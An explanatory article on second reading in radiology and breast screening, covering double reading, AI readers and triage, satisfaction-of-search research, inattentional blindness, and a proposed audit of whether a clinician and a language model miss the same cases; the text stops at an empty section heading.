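# When human experts and AI readers miss the same findings: second reading in radiology, pathology and screening

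## Second reading and what it is meant to catch

In second reading, a second reader, either another expert or a computer program, also examines a medical image or tissue slide, mainly to catch abnormalities that the first reader missed. Most European countries have two people read each screening mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), and radiology departments are now giving artificial intelligence (AI) software a share of the work. A second reader can add only findings that the first missed, so two readers who tend to overlook the same things gain little from each other, however good each is alone.

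In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) used a chest CT scan from clinical practice in an experiment on attention. They asked radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical images, to mark every lung nodule of 3 mm or more. Lung nodules are small spots in the lung that can be early cancers. The scan has 66 slices and contains 11 nodules. It also shows enlarged lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, which is visible on 17 of the slices and is about thirty times the size of the smallest nodules.

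Suppose that a radiologist marks most of the nodules but does not mention the breast mass. The hospital then runs a nodule detector over the same scan. (The experiment itself did not involve any software.) NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and technologies, lists several commercial products designed to help detect and measure lung nodules and assess their growth. The detector marks one nodule that the radiologist overlooked, which is what the hospital bought it for, but it does not mark the mass. After two readings, the patient's report covers her lungs and omits the mass.

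### From the clinical question to the discovery of a miss

A reading begins with a clinical question from the referring doctor or the screening programme, such as whether there are lung nodules or any sign of breast cancer. Abnormalities of the kind named in the question are the target findings. The reader searches the image, decides which suspicious spots matter, and writes a report. In screening, the report is essentially a decision on whether to call the person back for more tests.

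An omission, or miss, is an abnormality visible in the image that the reader does not report. *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors of perception, where the radiologist does not notice the abnormality, from errors of interpretation, where the radiologist notices it but misjudges it. Fatigue, distraction and searching less carefully after a first finding all contribute. The cause makes no difference to the patient, because the cancer is missing from the report either way.

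Nobody knows about a miss when it happens, but a later scan often reveals it. Chotai and colleagues describe a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast, which appeared as a mass on the mammogram. A CT scan to see how far the disease had spread then showed a second mass in the left breast. When radiologists went back to the mammogram, they found an asymmetry in that breast that had been missed in the original reading.

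Screening programmes have a more systematic source of such discoveries in interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. In England, under the official guidance *Breast screening* (2024), at least two reviewers examine the earlier mammograms of each woman with an interval cancer. They first read the mammograms independently, without seeing the images from the diagnosis, and then check whether anything they marked is where the cancer was found. They place the case in one of three main classes: nothing to report on the earlier images, something visible with hindsight that not every reader would have acted on, or an obvious cancer that all the reviewers would have acted on.

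Most interval cancers are not misses. For every 1,000 women screened in England, screening detects about 9 cancers, and about 3 more appear before the next screen. Roughly 80% of these interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, 13% showed changes so subtle that most readers would have passed them as normal, and 7%, or about one for every 5,000 women screened, were cancers that most readers would have detected. The subtle cases show that visibility is a matter of degree, so any count of misses depends on how subtle a change reviewers still count as one.

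Reviews of this kind exist for the cancer that the programme looks for, but there is no comparable routine for a breast mass on a chest CT ordered for the lungs. Such a mass is likely to be discovered when the patient feels a lump or has a scan for another reason.

### Sensitivity, specificity and recall

Three measures describe how well a reader, or a pair of readers, does. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reading picks out. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reading correctly clears. Recall, in screening, is the share of all those screened whom the programme calls back for further tests. (In machine learning "recall" is another word for sensitivity, a regular source of confusion when software developers and screening staff compare figures.)

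The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) assume that 7 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer and round the results to whole numbers of women.

| Per 1,000 women screened | One reader | Two readers, with disagreements resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5 | 6 |
| Cancers missed | 2 | 1 |
| Women without cancer called back | 50 | 40 |
| Women without cancer cleared | 943 | 953 |

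With one reader, sensitivity is 5 out of 7 (71%), specificity is 943 out of 993 (95%), and recall is 55 out of 1,000 (5.5%). With two readers, the figures are 86%, 96% and 4.6%. Rounding matters with so few cancers, and the guideline's unrounded estimates of sensitivity are 75% and 83%. The figures are best taken as an illustration because they rest on three studies from the days of film mammography. Another estimate in the same guideline, based on four studies, two of which were also used for the table, suggests that slightly more women are called back under double reading. The table is therefore not enough to tell whether a second reader increases or reduces false alarms.

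All these measures need a reference standard, the best available account of what was there. In breast screening this usually means the cancers that screening found plus the interval cancers that followed. On the English figures, counting every interval cancer as a miss gives a sensitivity of 9 out of 12, or 75%. Counting only the fifth of interval cancers with some visible sign on the earlier image raises it to about 94%. Sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. England counts interval cancers over 36 months and Norway over 24, matching how often each country invites women back.

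### Double reading in breast screening

Double reading means that two trained people each read every examination. European programmes adopted it to raise sensitivity, reasoning that a second reader who does not know the first reader's opinion will notice some of the lesions the first one missed. Chotai and colleagues, for example, describe a 41-year-old woman whose mammogram had a faint distortion of the tissue, visible in only one of the two standard views. One reader did not report it. The other asked for her to come back, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer.

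Second reading is meant to catch single-reader finds, which are abnormalities that one reader reports and the other misses. But if a programme calls back every woman whom either reader marks, it also collects the false alarms of both, and specificity falls. Programmes therefore have the two readers discuss disagreements until they reach consensus, or have a third reader or a panel decide, which is known as arbitration.

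Procedures for second reading vary. In England, *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025) makes double reading compulsory for all screening examinations. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes practice at 46 English centres between 2012 and 2014, when 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 sent them to a group of two or more. Some centres also reviewed cases in which both readers wanted to call the woman back. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Norwegian system, in which each radiologist gives each breast a score from 1 (negative or benign) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). A score of 2 or more from either radiologist sends the case to a consensus meeting.

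English centres also differed on whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision. The screening software can replace it with the word "Entered", but many centres did not use that option. Independent reading, in which neither reader sees the other's result, matters because people tend to adopt a colleague's view. A second reader who goes along with a mistaken all-clear adds nothing, and going along with a mistaken alarm removes the disagreement that would have sent the case to arbitration.

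Which cases the second reader receives matters just as much. In the United States a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. In Canada, where readers are in short supply, the most realistic option according to the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* (abnormal call rates) is a second reading of only the cases that the first reader wants to call back. This can remove false alarms, but it cannot recover a cancer that the first reader missed, because nobody looks again at a mammogram passed as normal.

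Full double reading can also let through a shared miss, an abnormality that both readers fail to report. Arbitration starts from a disagreement or, in some centres, from two positive readings, but a shared miss produces two normal results, the same record as a healthy woman's examination. The value of the second reader therefore depends on complementarity, the extent to which each reader catches what the other misses. Suppose two readers each find 5 of the 7 cancers in the table above. If they miss the same 2, the pair finds 5. If their misses do not overlap, the pair marks all 7, though arbitration may still reject some of them. Posso and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, accordingly suggest that double reading may matter less where radiologists already agree closely.

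### Where an AI reader can go

Double reading takes a lot of skilled time. A reader spends 33 to 48 seconds on average on each mammogram, according to the European Commission, and the United Kingdom does more than 2 million screening examinations a year, so the second reading alone takes roughly 20,000 hours a year. Several European countries are short of breast radiologists. Much of the interest in AI readers comes from this shortage, and the rest from the hope that software will find cancers that people miss. The two aims can conflict, because the arrangement that saves the most reading time also leaves the fewest people looking at each image.

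An AI reader can serve as an independent second reader. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes two versions of this in breast screening. In one, the software's reading counts as the second reading whenever it agrees with the first human reader, and a second person reads the case only when they disagree. In the other, two people read every case, and if both pass a case that the software flags, an arbitrator reviews it. This version can only add to what the two people found. The first version saves far more labour, but if the first radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, the case never reaches the second person, who might have caught it.

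Software can also work as a concurrent aid, marking suspicious areas or displaying a score while the radiologist reads. The two readings are then not independent. A mark can draw attention to something the radiologist would have passed over, but the radiologist may also conclude that an unmarked area needs no further search. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on what a machine flags or doesn't flag instead of searching for oneself.

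In triage, the software sorts cases before anyone reads them. Sometimes it only changes the order, moving a suspected brain bleed to the top of the list, and a radiologist still reads every scan. Sometimes it sets apparently normal cases aside and no radiologist reads them, so any abnormality the software missed in them stays missed. The commercial system that Hovda and colleagues studied combines such a filter with a safety net. A programme might configure it to label half of all examinations negative and the most suspicious 1% positive, and leave the rest to radiologists.

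The last role is a check on the finished report. The radiologist reads and reports unaided. A program then extracts the findings from the text, compares them with the marks made by an image detector, and alerts the radiologist only if the detector marked something that the report omits. In the chest CT case, this check would flag the overlooked nodule but not the breast mass, which is missing from both the report and the detector's marks.

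European guidance so far treats AI as an addition to two human readers. In the July 2026 printing of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, the expert group suggests double reading with AI support over double reading without it, and advises against replacing double reading with a single AI-supported reader. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low.

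### Two kinds of shared miss

Suppose that one of the 11 nodules in the chest CT lies against a blood vessel of similar brightness, and that neither the radiologist nor the detector marks it. This is a shared miss of a target finding, because both readers were looking for nodules. A different second reader might have marked it, such as a more sensitive program, a program trained on other images, or another radiologist. The useful measure of any candidate is how often it misses the same nodules as the first reader.

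The breast mass is a finding outside the question, meaning a medically important abnormality of a kind that the clinical question does not name. A better nodule detector would not help, because even one that marked every nodule in every scan would have no way to report a breast mass. Radiologists are trained to recognise a breast mass and have good reason to report one they notice, so the omission is a lapse that another radiologist might avoid. But a second radiologist who is also told to mark nodules could make the same mistake. A second reader given a wider or different question would help.

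Whether a finding is a target depends on how the question is worded. If the request is to mark lung nodules, the enlarged lymph nodes in the same scan are outside the question. If the request is to look for signs of cancer in the chest, the lymph nodes and the breast mass are both targets, and leaving them out counts as an error in any audit of the reading.

Ordinary performance figures cover only target findings. For most of the scans in their experiment, Williams and colleagues took the reference standard from an existing image collection, in which four chest radiologists had marked the nodules, reviewed one another's anonymous marks and then made their final decisions. Such a list is a sound basis for measuring how well someone finds nodules. But if a radiologist and a detector together marked all 11 nodules, their combined sensitivity would be 100%, whether or not either noticed the breast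 mass.

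## Why human readers leave findings out

Once a reader has found one abnormality in an image, they are more likely to leave a second one unreported. The case of the 48-year-old woman with an obvious mass in her right breast and a missed asymmetry in her left fits this pattern. W. J. Tuddenham, in 1962, and M. J. Smith, in a 1967 book on diagnostic error, both suspected that the first discovery satisfies the reader, who then stops looking too soon. Radiologists still call the effect "satisfaction of search", while psychologists prefer "subsequent search misses", which does not presume a cause. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, it accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error.

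For about thirty years nobody tested the idea, partly because ordinary cases don't test it well. For example, when Ashman and colleagues studied bone X-rays with several abnormalities each, radiologists detected about 78% of the first findings and only about 40% of the second and third. But readers tend to find the easiest abnormality first, so the later ones may simply have been harder to see.

In 1990 Kevin Berbaum and colleagues took chest X-rays that showed a real abnormality and made a second copy of each, identical except for a simulated lung nodule. They chose nodules because few other abnormalities could be faked convincingly on an X-ray. Radiologists read both versions and were worse at detecting the original abnormality when the nodule was present. The nodule was the only change to the image, so the original abnormality was no harder to see, and the drop in detection had to come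 from how the radiologists read the image.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Tuddenham and Smith's explanation was that readers stop searching early. Berbaum's group later proposed two others. One, which psychologists call perceptual set, is that finding a nodule makes the reader look for things that resemble nodules, so a broken rib or an enlarged heart becomes easier to overlook. The other is that making sense of the nodule and keeping it in mind leaves less attention and working memory for recognising anything else.

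The explanations lead to different expectations about how long people read and where they look.

| Explanation | Reading time | Gaze | Second findings most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Shorter after the first finding | Never reaches the second finding, or leaves it sooner | Those that take longest to find |
| Search tuned to the first finding | Need not change | Drawn to areas that resemble the first finding | Those unlike the first |
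| Depleted mental resources | Need not change | May rest on the second finding without recognition | Those seen just after the first, or in cluttered areas |

The first tests went against the idea that radiologists miss findings because they stop searching early. In 1991 Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent about as long on X-rays with an added nodule as on the same X-rays without one, even though they missed more of the original abnormalities when the nodule was there. *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1998) recorded the eye movements of 20 radiologists. The radiologists looked at the abnormalities they missed for 7.80 seconds when the image contained a nodule and 7.45 seconds when it did not. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe treated early stopping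 as an idea that Berbaum had disproved.

Total reading time can hide a shortened search, however, because the time a reader spends examining and reporting a nodule can offset the time saved on the rest of the scan. Berbaum's group found signs of this in 2013 with chest CT scans, where they could time each part of the scan separately. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, with no significant difference in the total. Most of these readers were still in training, so the result may not apply to experienced radiologists. Samuel and colleagues (1995) found that radiologists did spend less time on chest X-rays with two abnormalities than on those with one, but the experiment had a 30-second limit, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.

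Evidence for the other two explanations comes mostly from laboratory tasks without medical images. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item, people missed fewer second items when the two were alike, and fewest when they were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so a search tuned to the first item cannot fully explain the misses. Cain and Mitroff found support for the depleted-resources explanation when they showed that people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared from the screen once found. People were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes landed on it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of landing on the first. Adamo and colleagues point out that each explanation has some support but none covers all the results.

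Eye-tracking researchers sort misses by whether the reader never looked at the abnormality, looked too briefly to recognise it, or looked long enough but dismissed it. In laboratory searches for letters, people never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Radiologists did look at most of the second findings they missed, perhaps because they know where abnormalities tend to appear.

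It is harder to tell whether a reader failed to recognise an abnormality or recognised it and dismissed it, because the usual method applies a single cut-off for viewing time, and some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. For *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000), Berbaum's group therefore asked 20 observers to say aloud what they were looking at and what made them suspicious as they read 58 chest X-rays. These accounts pointed to failed recognition more often than viewing times had. However, talking aloud may have changed the behaviour being studied, because it also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, possibly by making observers search more deliberately.

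### Faces in a forest

Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, re-examined early stopping with a task that let them time the search on its own. Participants looked for "ghosts", which were semi-transparent photographs of happy or angry faces blended into pictures of dense forest and jungle. The forest stood in for the complex texture of a medical image. A program placed some faces where they stood out and others where they blended in. Each scene contained zero, one or two faces. Participants clicked on every face they found, answered questions about it and kept searching until they decided to stop. They had 30 minutes for 60 scenes.

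The main comparison used a matched-triplet design. The researchers made three versions of each of 36 forest scenes: one with an obvious face and a faint one, one with only the obvious face, and one with only the faint face. They divided the participants into three groups and showed each group a different version of each scene, so each person saw each scene only once. The researchers could then compare a faint face beside an obvious one with the same faint face, in the same spot, on its own. The other 24 scenes were fillers that contained one obvious face or none.

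Sixty members of the public took part online. The researchers also ran a shorter version with 18 radiologists at the 2023 European Congress of Radiology in Vienna.

| | 60 lay observers | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face found when alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face found beside an obvious one | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Obvious face found when alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Average time before stopping, lone faint face missed | 16.5 s | 31.9 s |
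| Average time before stopping, obvious face found and faint face missed | 12.8 s | 21.2 s |

The last two rows show how long participants searched before giving up with a faint face still undiscovered. Lay observers stopped almost four seconds sooner when they had already found an obvious face. Their times exclude time spent answering questions about a face, but a programming error meant this time couldn't be subtracted for the radiologists, so their 21.2 seconds includes time spent reporting the obvious face. Hollingworth and colleagues estimate that the radiologists' search itself took about 17.5 seconds, which would make their early stopping more pronounced than the table suggests.

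People also differed in how long they kept looking. After finding the obvious face in a scene that held no other, some lay observers searched for an average of only 2.4 more seconds and others for 21.2. Those who searched longer found more of the faint faces in two-face scenes (a correlation of 0.54). They also lost less from having an obvious face in the picture, but that correlation was weaker (−0.32) and accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. Each person's loss was measured from only 12 scenes of each kind, so chance probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. These correlations don't show that making hurried readers search longer would solve the problem, and the experiment did not test that. It also could not examine individual differences among the radiologists.

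The radiologists' drop of 18.5 percentage points is larger than the lay observers' 10.2, but this does not show that radiologists are more prone to the effect. The researchers had calculated that they needed about 40 people for a reliable result and could recruit only 18, about half of them still in training. The radiologists were also closer to the time limit, using an average of 26.9 of their 30 seconds per scene, while the lay observers used 18.6. The result does suggest that learning to read medical images does not give people a general habit of continuing to search after a first find.

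### Correcting for the easy cases

The comparison of 58.3% with 48.1% includes every two-face scene, even those in which the participant found the faint face first or missed the obvious one. A stricter test of satisfaction of search would include only scenes in which the participant found the obvious face first or found only that face. In those scenes, the lay observers also found the faint face 46.2% of the time.

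Comparing 46.2% with 58.3% would exaggerate the effect. People find a faint face first when it is easy for them, and the stricter test excludes those scenes from the two-face figure. The single-face figure still includes the easy scenes, so the two-face figure would look worse even if finding one face had no influence on finding the other.

Becker and colleagues (2020) worked out how large this distortion should be. Let F be the share of faint faces that people find when there is no other face. Let O be the share of scenes, among those in which they find both faces, where they find the obvious one first. If finding the obvious face does no harm, the rate to expect in the stricter test is

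expected rate = (F × O) / (F × O + 1 − F)

F is 0.583. The lay observers found both faces in 46.7% of two-face scenes, with the obvious one first in 41.1% and the faint one first in 5.6%, so O is 41.1 / 46.7, or 0.88. Suppose there are 1,000 two-face scenes in which people always find the obvious face and it doesn't make the faint one harder to find. They would find the faint face in 583 scenes and miss it in 417. They would find the obvious face first in 88% of the 583, or 513 scenes. The stricter test excludes the other 70, which leaves 513 successes in 930 scenes, or 55.2%. The published figure is 55.4%, and the small difference probably comes from averaging over individual participants.

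The observed 46.2% is about 9 points below this expected rate. A naive comparison would have given a gap of 12 points, about a quarter of which came from discarding easy cases. For the radiologists, the observed rate was 47.4% and the expected rate was 66.3%.

Adamo and colleagues describe a version of Becker's formula that uses only images with two targets. In that version, F is the 48.1% from the two-face scenes, so the expected rate falls to about 45% and the loss disappears. But this in effect compares scenes in which people found the obvious face with scenes in which they missed it, and they missed it in only 5%, which is too few for a good comparison. The single-face scenes are a better baseline here, although they don't show whether people did worse because they had found the obvious face or merely because it was in the picture.

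Audits of radiology departments have the same selection problem. Suppose an auditor compares how often radiologists report a second abnormality after a first with how often they report similar abnormalities that occur alone. The abnormalities that readers notice second will tend to be harder to detect, so the audit will overstate how much finding the first abnormality made readers miss the second.

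### Missed, or seen and not reported

A reader can report fewer abnormalities because they have become worse at telling abnormal from normal, or because they have adopted a stricter threshold for reporting. With a stricter threshold, the reader can tell the two apart as well as before but wants more certainty before reporting a finding, which leads to fewer false alarms as well as fewer true findings. To distinguish a loss of accuracy from a stricter threshold, researchers ask readers how confident they are in each finding and plot true findings against false alarms at every level of confidence.

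Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) repeated the original film experiment with digital X-rays 25 years later, in *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays contained a different abnormality. Adding the nodule made no measurable difference to accuracy, but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report. Counting reports made with any degree of confidence, they found 47% of the other abnormalities without the nodule and 40% with it. Their false reports of abnormalities other than nodules also fell, from 17% to 12%. They spent about the same time on the images either way.

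When the researchers reanalysed their older film studies in the same way, they found a similar reluctance, which they had missed at the time, along with a real loss of accuracy. They could not explain why only the reluctance remained in 2015, though they suggested that changes in training and practice might be responsible. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with radiologists near the end of their working day, and again the main change was reluctance. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* reports that the reluctance also persisted when readers worked through a spoken checklist. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell found that computer prompts did not counteract satisfaction of search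 either.

These results fit poorly with the forest experiment but do not flatly contradict it. The 2015 study measured total inspection time, which can conceal early stopping, as the CT study showed. The forest experiment did not separate accuracy from reluctance. Its lay participants clicked on places without a face in 4.6% of single-face scenes and 3.2% of two-face scenes, so reluctance may have played some part there too. The 2015 study deserves more weight for clinical reading because its participants were radiologists reading chest X-rays, but the forest experiment measured search time better. Together, the studies make early stopping a likely cause of some second misses, particularly under time pressure, but its share in clinical practice is unknown.

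In second reading, it matters in practice whether a reader failed to detect a finding or was reluctant to report it. A radiologist who half-noticed something and left it out of the report may readily accept it when a colleague points it out. But if two reluctant readers both notice a finding and leave it out, their reports will look the same as if neither had seen it.

### Findings that the question hides

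Participants in these experiments missed things they were looking for. The forest searchers knew there might be two faces, and the radiologists were reading chest X-rays for many kinds of abnormality. Wolfe and colleagues argue in *How did I miss that?* (2017) that satisfaction of search is therefore a poor model for a cancer that a radiologist overlooks while looking for pneumonia. Such a finding usually differs in type from the target. It may also be the only abnormality in the image, in which case the reader has found nothing to satisfy the search.

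A closer match is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something plainly visible while attention is on another task. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris (1999) asked people to count the passes in a ball game, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla costume walk through the game. Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013) inserted a picture of a gorilla, about the size of a matchbox, into a chest CT scan and asked radiologists to look for lung nodules. Most of the radiologists (83%) did not notice the gorilla. People without medical training missed it even more often, which suggests that expertise may give some protection.

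Radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla in a lung, so the breast mass used by Williams and colleagues was a fairer test. Fifty radiologists, about half of them in training, marked lung nodules in a series of CT scans, and the scan with the 9.1 cm mass always came last. Afterwards they were asked whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, and then specifically whether the scan showed signs of breast cancer or enlarged lymph nodes. Thirty-three (66%) answered no for breast cancer, and 15 (30%) answered no for the lymph nodes.

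If anything, this way of counting overstated how many radiologists detected the cancer. Answering yes to the direct question about breast cancer counted as a detection, but two of the 17 who said yes had just said that they noticed no other relevant findings. The question itself may have prompted their answer.

Experience made no difference to whether readers detected the mass. Those who detected it had an average of 12.8 years since medical school, and those who missed it had 12.1. The two groups found almost the same share of the nodules (60% and 58%), and specialists in chest imaging did no better than the rest. The gorilla result may therefore reflect how hard it is for beginners to search for nodules more than any protection from expertise.

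The eye-tracking data are less clear. Radiologists who detected the mass looked at it for 2.3 seconds on average, compared with half a second for those who did not, but the difference fell short of the researchers' standard of evidence. Those who missed it also finished the scan about 24 seconds sooner on average. Williams and colleagues conclude that early stopping does not explain the misses, but times varied so much from person to person that their statistics are inconclusive. Location probably played a part, since the breast mass lay outside the chest wall, further from where anyone would look for lung nodules than the lymph nodes, which lay inside it and which fewer people missed.

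To check that the mass was easy enough to see, the researchers showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked which abnormalities were present. Only one (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. But these radiologists chose their answers from a list that included "a breast mass" and "lymphadenopathy" (enlarged lymph nodes), so they effectively knew what to check for. They also saw only two scans, on their own computers, without a long search for nodules beforehand. The mass was therefore plainly visible to radiologists who thought to look for it, but we don't know how many would have missed it after an open request, such as to report anything abnormal in the chest. That figure could be anywhere between 3% and 66%. Both groups also saw the mass in only a single scan, with display settings meant for the lungs.

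### When the question is "Is this a melanoma?"

The same thing happens outside radiology, and with many more than two readers. An ophthalmologist referred a 49-year-old patient with a dark spot on the white of the left eye to a specialist eye hospital, asking it to rule out melanoma, a dangerous cancer. A fast-moving piece of metal had injured that eye ten years earlier. The request appeared in the notes at each of several visits. A CT scan showed that the spot was a metal fragment. Twelve specialists then examined the patient at a teaching conference and agreed that the spot was not a melanoma and that the fragment could stay in place.

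Then one ophthalmologist remarked that the patient's left iris was darker than the right, and the others had to examine him again to confirm it. In an eye with a metal fragment, this colour change is a classic sign of siderosis, a slow iron poisoning that can cause blindness. The treatment is to remove the metal promptly. The patient had noticed the change himself but thought it unimportant. The specialists had answered the referral question correctly and, before that remark, were about to send him home.

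Zamir and Atkinson, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Skills in Specialist Examinations Should Include Lessons Learnt*, tested how the question asked affected what nine trainee eye specialists found in a practice examination. They used four real patients with important findings that other specialists had missed or nearly missed. One patient had moles at the back of the eye that need lifelong monitoring because they can turn cancerous. The trainees were first asked whether her glaucoma was under control, which was the kind of request that had come with her. If they missed the moles, the examiner asked them to look at the back of the eye and say what they found.

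In the 35 usable examinations across the four patients, the trainees noticed the key finding immediately in 8 (23%), found it only after the more direct question in 22 (63%), and missed it both times in 5. All seven trainees who had overlooked the moles found them when asked to look there, so they clearly knew how to recognise the condition. But the second question came with a second look at the patient, and Zamir and Atkinson acknowledge that the extra look may have helped. The question also told the trainees where to look. Like the result with the list in the breast-mass experiment, this result therefore shows what people can see when directed to it, not what they would find if asked only to look more broadly.

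### Which misses another reader could recover

A second reader will often be tempted to stop early for the same reason as the first. In the forest experiment, almost everyone found the obvious face and was then tempted to move on. Independent reading does not remove this temptation, because the second reader makes the same easy discovery unaided. Individuals differ widely, though, so the second reader may search for longer. The second reader could also start from the first reader's findings and look only for others, but the second reading would then no longer be independent.

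When radiologists miss a finding because of the question they were asked, a second reader is likely to help more if asked a different question. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that readers miss the breast mass independently of one another. If a radiologist searching for nodules misses it 66% of the time, two will both miss it about 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66). If the second radiologist instead has the list of abnormalities and misses the mass 3% of the time, both will miss it about 2% of the time (0.66 × 0.03). The 2% is too optimistic because the list included the mass. The 44% may also be too optimistic, because two people given the same task are likely to neglect the same parts of the scan.

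Case records can help distinguish the two causes. Satisfaction of search is a plausible cause if the missed abnormality is of the kind named in the request and the report describes another, more obvious one. The evidence is stronger if the reader finished soon after the first finding, but checking this requires a system that logs when each finding was marked, not only when the report was signed. The request is the more likely cause if it did not mention that kind of abnormality and the reader either found nothing else or searched for as long as usual. Some cases fit both descriptions. For example, a radiologist who marks several nodules but overlooks a breast mass has already found something and was also asked about something else, and the record of a single reading cannot show which mattered more.

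## Measuring whether two readers miss the same cases

Multiplying two radiologists' separate miss rates produced the estimate that both would overlook the breast mass 44% of the time while searching for nodules. This calculation is correct only if each reader is equally likely to miss a finding whether or not the other misses it. A hospital can check this for its own readers by giving both the same cases and counting how often they miss the same ones.

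*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a procedure, called a paired-error audit, for measuring whether two readers miss the same cases. It is meant for hospitals considering a large language model, an AI system that works mainly with text, as a second opinion on diagnoses, but the same steps apply to scans and slides.

### The four-cell table

The clinician records a diagnosis and a plan before seeing anything from the model. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether both were right, both were wrong, or only one was wrong. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases:

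| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The model could correct the clinician's error in 80 cases. In another 60, following the model instead of the clinician would introduce an error, and in 15 both are wrong.

For scans and slides, the table should contain only cases in which the finding is present, because "wrong" means that the reader missed it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a radiologist working with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and they restricted their calculations to patients with cancer. Nobody can miss a cancer in a healthy woman, so including healthy women makes independent misses look clustered. In the European figures, a single reader misses 2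 of the 7 cancers among 1,000 women. If two such readers miss independently, they should share about 0.6 misses (2 × 2 / 7). The same calculation over all 1,000 women gives 0.004 (2 × 2 / 1,000). One shared miss would be less than twice the expected number by the first method and 250 times by the second.

Each finding in a scan needs its own entry with its location, because two readers who overlook different nodules in the same scan have not missed the same finding.

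Several measures summarise the table. Let h be the clinician's error rate, a the model's error rate and s the rate at which both are wrong.

| Measure | Calculation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-miss rate | s | 1.5% |
| Shared-miss rate expected under independence | h × a = 9.5% × 7.5% | 0.71% |
| Chance that the model is wrong when the clinician is | s / h = 15 / 95 | 16% |
| Correlation coefficient (phi) | see below | 0.10 |

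Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes:

phi = (s − h × a) / √(h × (1 − h) × a × (1 − a))

It is zero when the errors are independent, positive when they tend to fall on the same cases, and negative when they tend to fall on different cases.

The same 15 cases can look alarming or negligible depending on the measure. Shared errors are 2.1 times as common as independence predicts, but the correlation is only 0.10. The model is also right in 80 (84%) of the 95 cases that the clinician got wrong. An independent model with the same error rate would have been right in about 88 of them, so the overlap leaves roughly 8 more cases that both readers get wrong.

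The 84% is the most useful figure for deciding whether to add a second reader, because it is the share of the first reader's errors that the second could correct. The ratio and phi show whether multiplying the two error rates is a safe way to estimate how often both readers are wrong. Phi can mislead when errors are rare. In this example, it would have been only −0.09 even if the clinician and the model had never been wrong on the same case.

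### How many cases an audit needs

Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to decide before the audit how much overlap they will accept. As an example, they suggest rejecting a model if the shared-error rate is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts, or 0.86% here. The observed rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%, so this model narrowly fails. If the interval includes the threshold, the audit is inconclusive, and the hospital must check more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

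A good result is much harder to establish. At these error rates, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases. To pass, the whole confidence interval must fall below the threshold, which requires 2 or fewer shared errors when about 7 are expected by chance. With 20,000 cases, the same pair would pass 60% of the time.

Fewer cases are needed when misses are more common. If two readers each miss a quarter of cancers, the same calculation gives a 60% chance of passing with about 2,200 cancers. In England, about 12 cancers per 1,000 screened women are found at screening or in the following interval, so collecting 2,200 would require screening roughly 180,000 women. A single hospital is unlikely to screen that many, but a national programme could.

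This threshold tests for independence rather than usefulness, so it would reject the model in the example even though that model could correct 84% of the clinician's errors. Amoei and colleagues also want the model to be accurate enough, the harm from its own errors to be manageable, and a separate, stricter limit on shared errors that could cause serious harm. If such cases make up 1% of the total, an audit of 1,000 will contain about 10, enough to notice a problem but not to estimate its size. Amoei and colleagues also recommend repeating the audit after any significant change to the model, because an updated model can be more accurate on average while missing more of the cases that clinicians miss.

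The procedure is still a proposal. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed language model. The procedure also tests the two readers separately, and their errors may become more alike once one sees the other's answer.

### Hard cases produce overlap on their own

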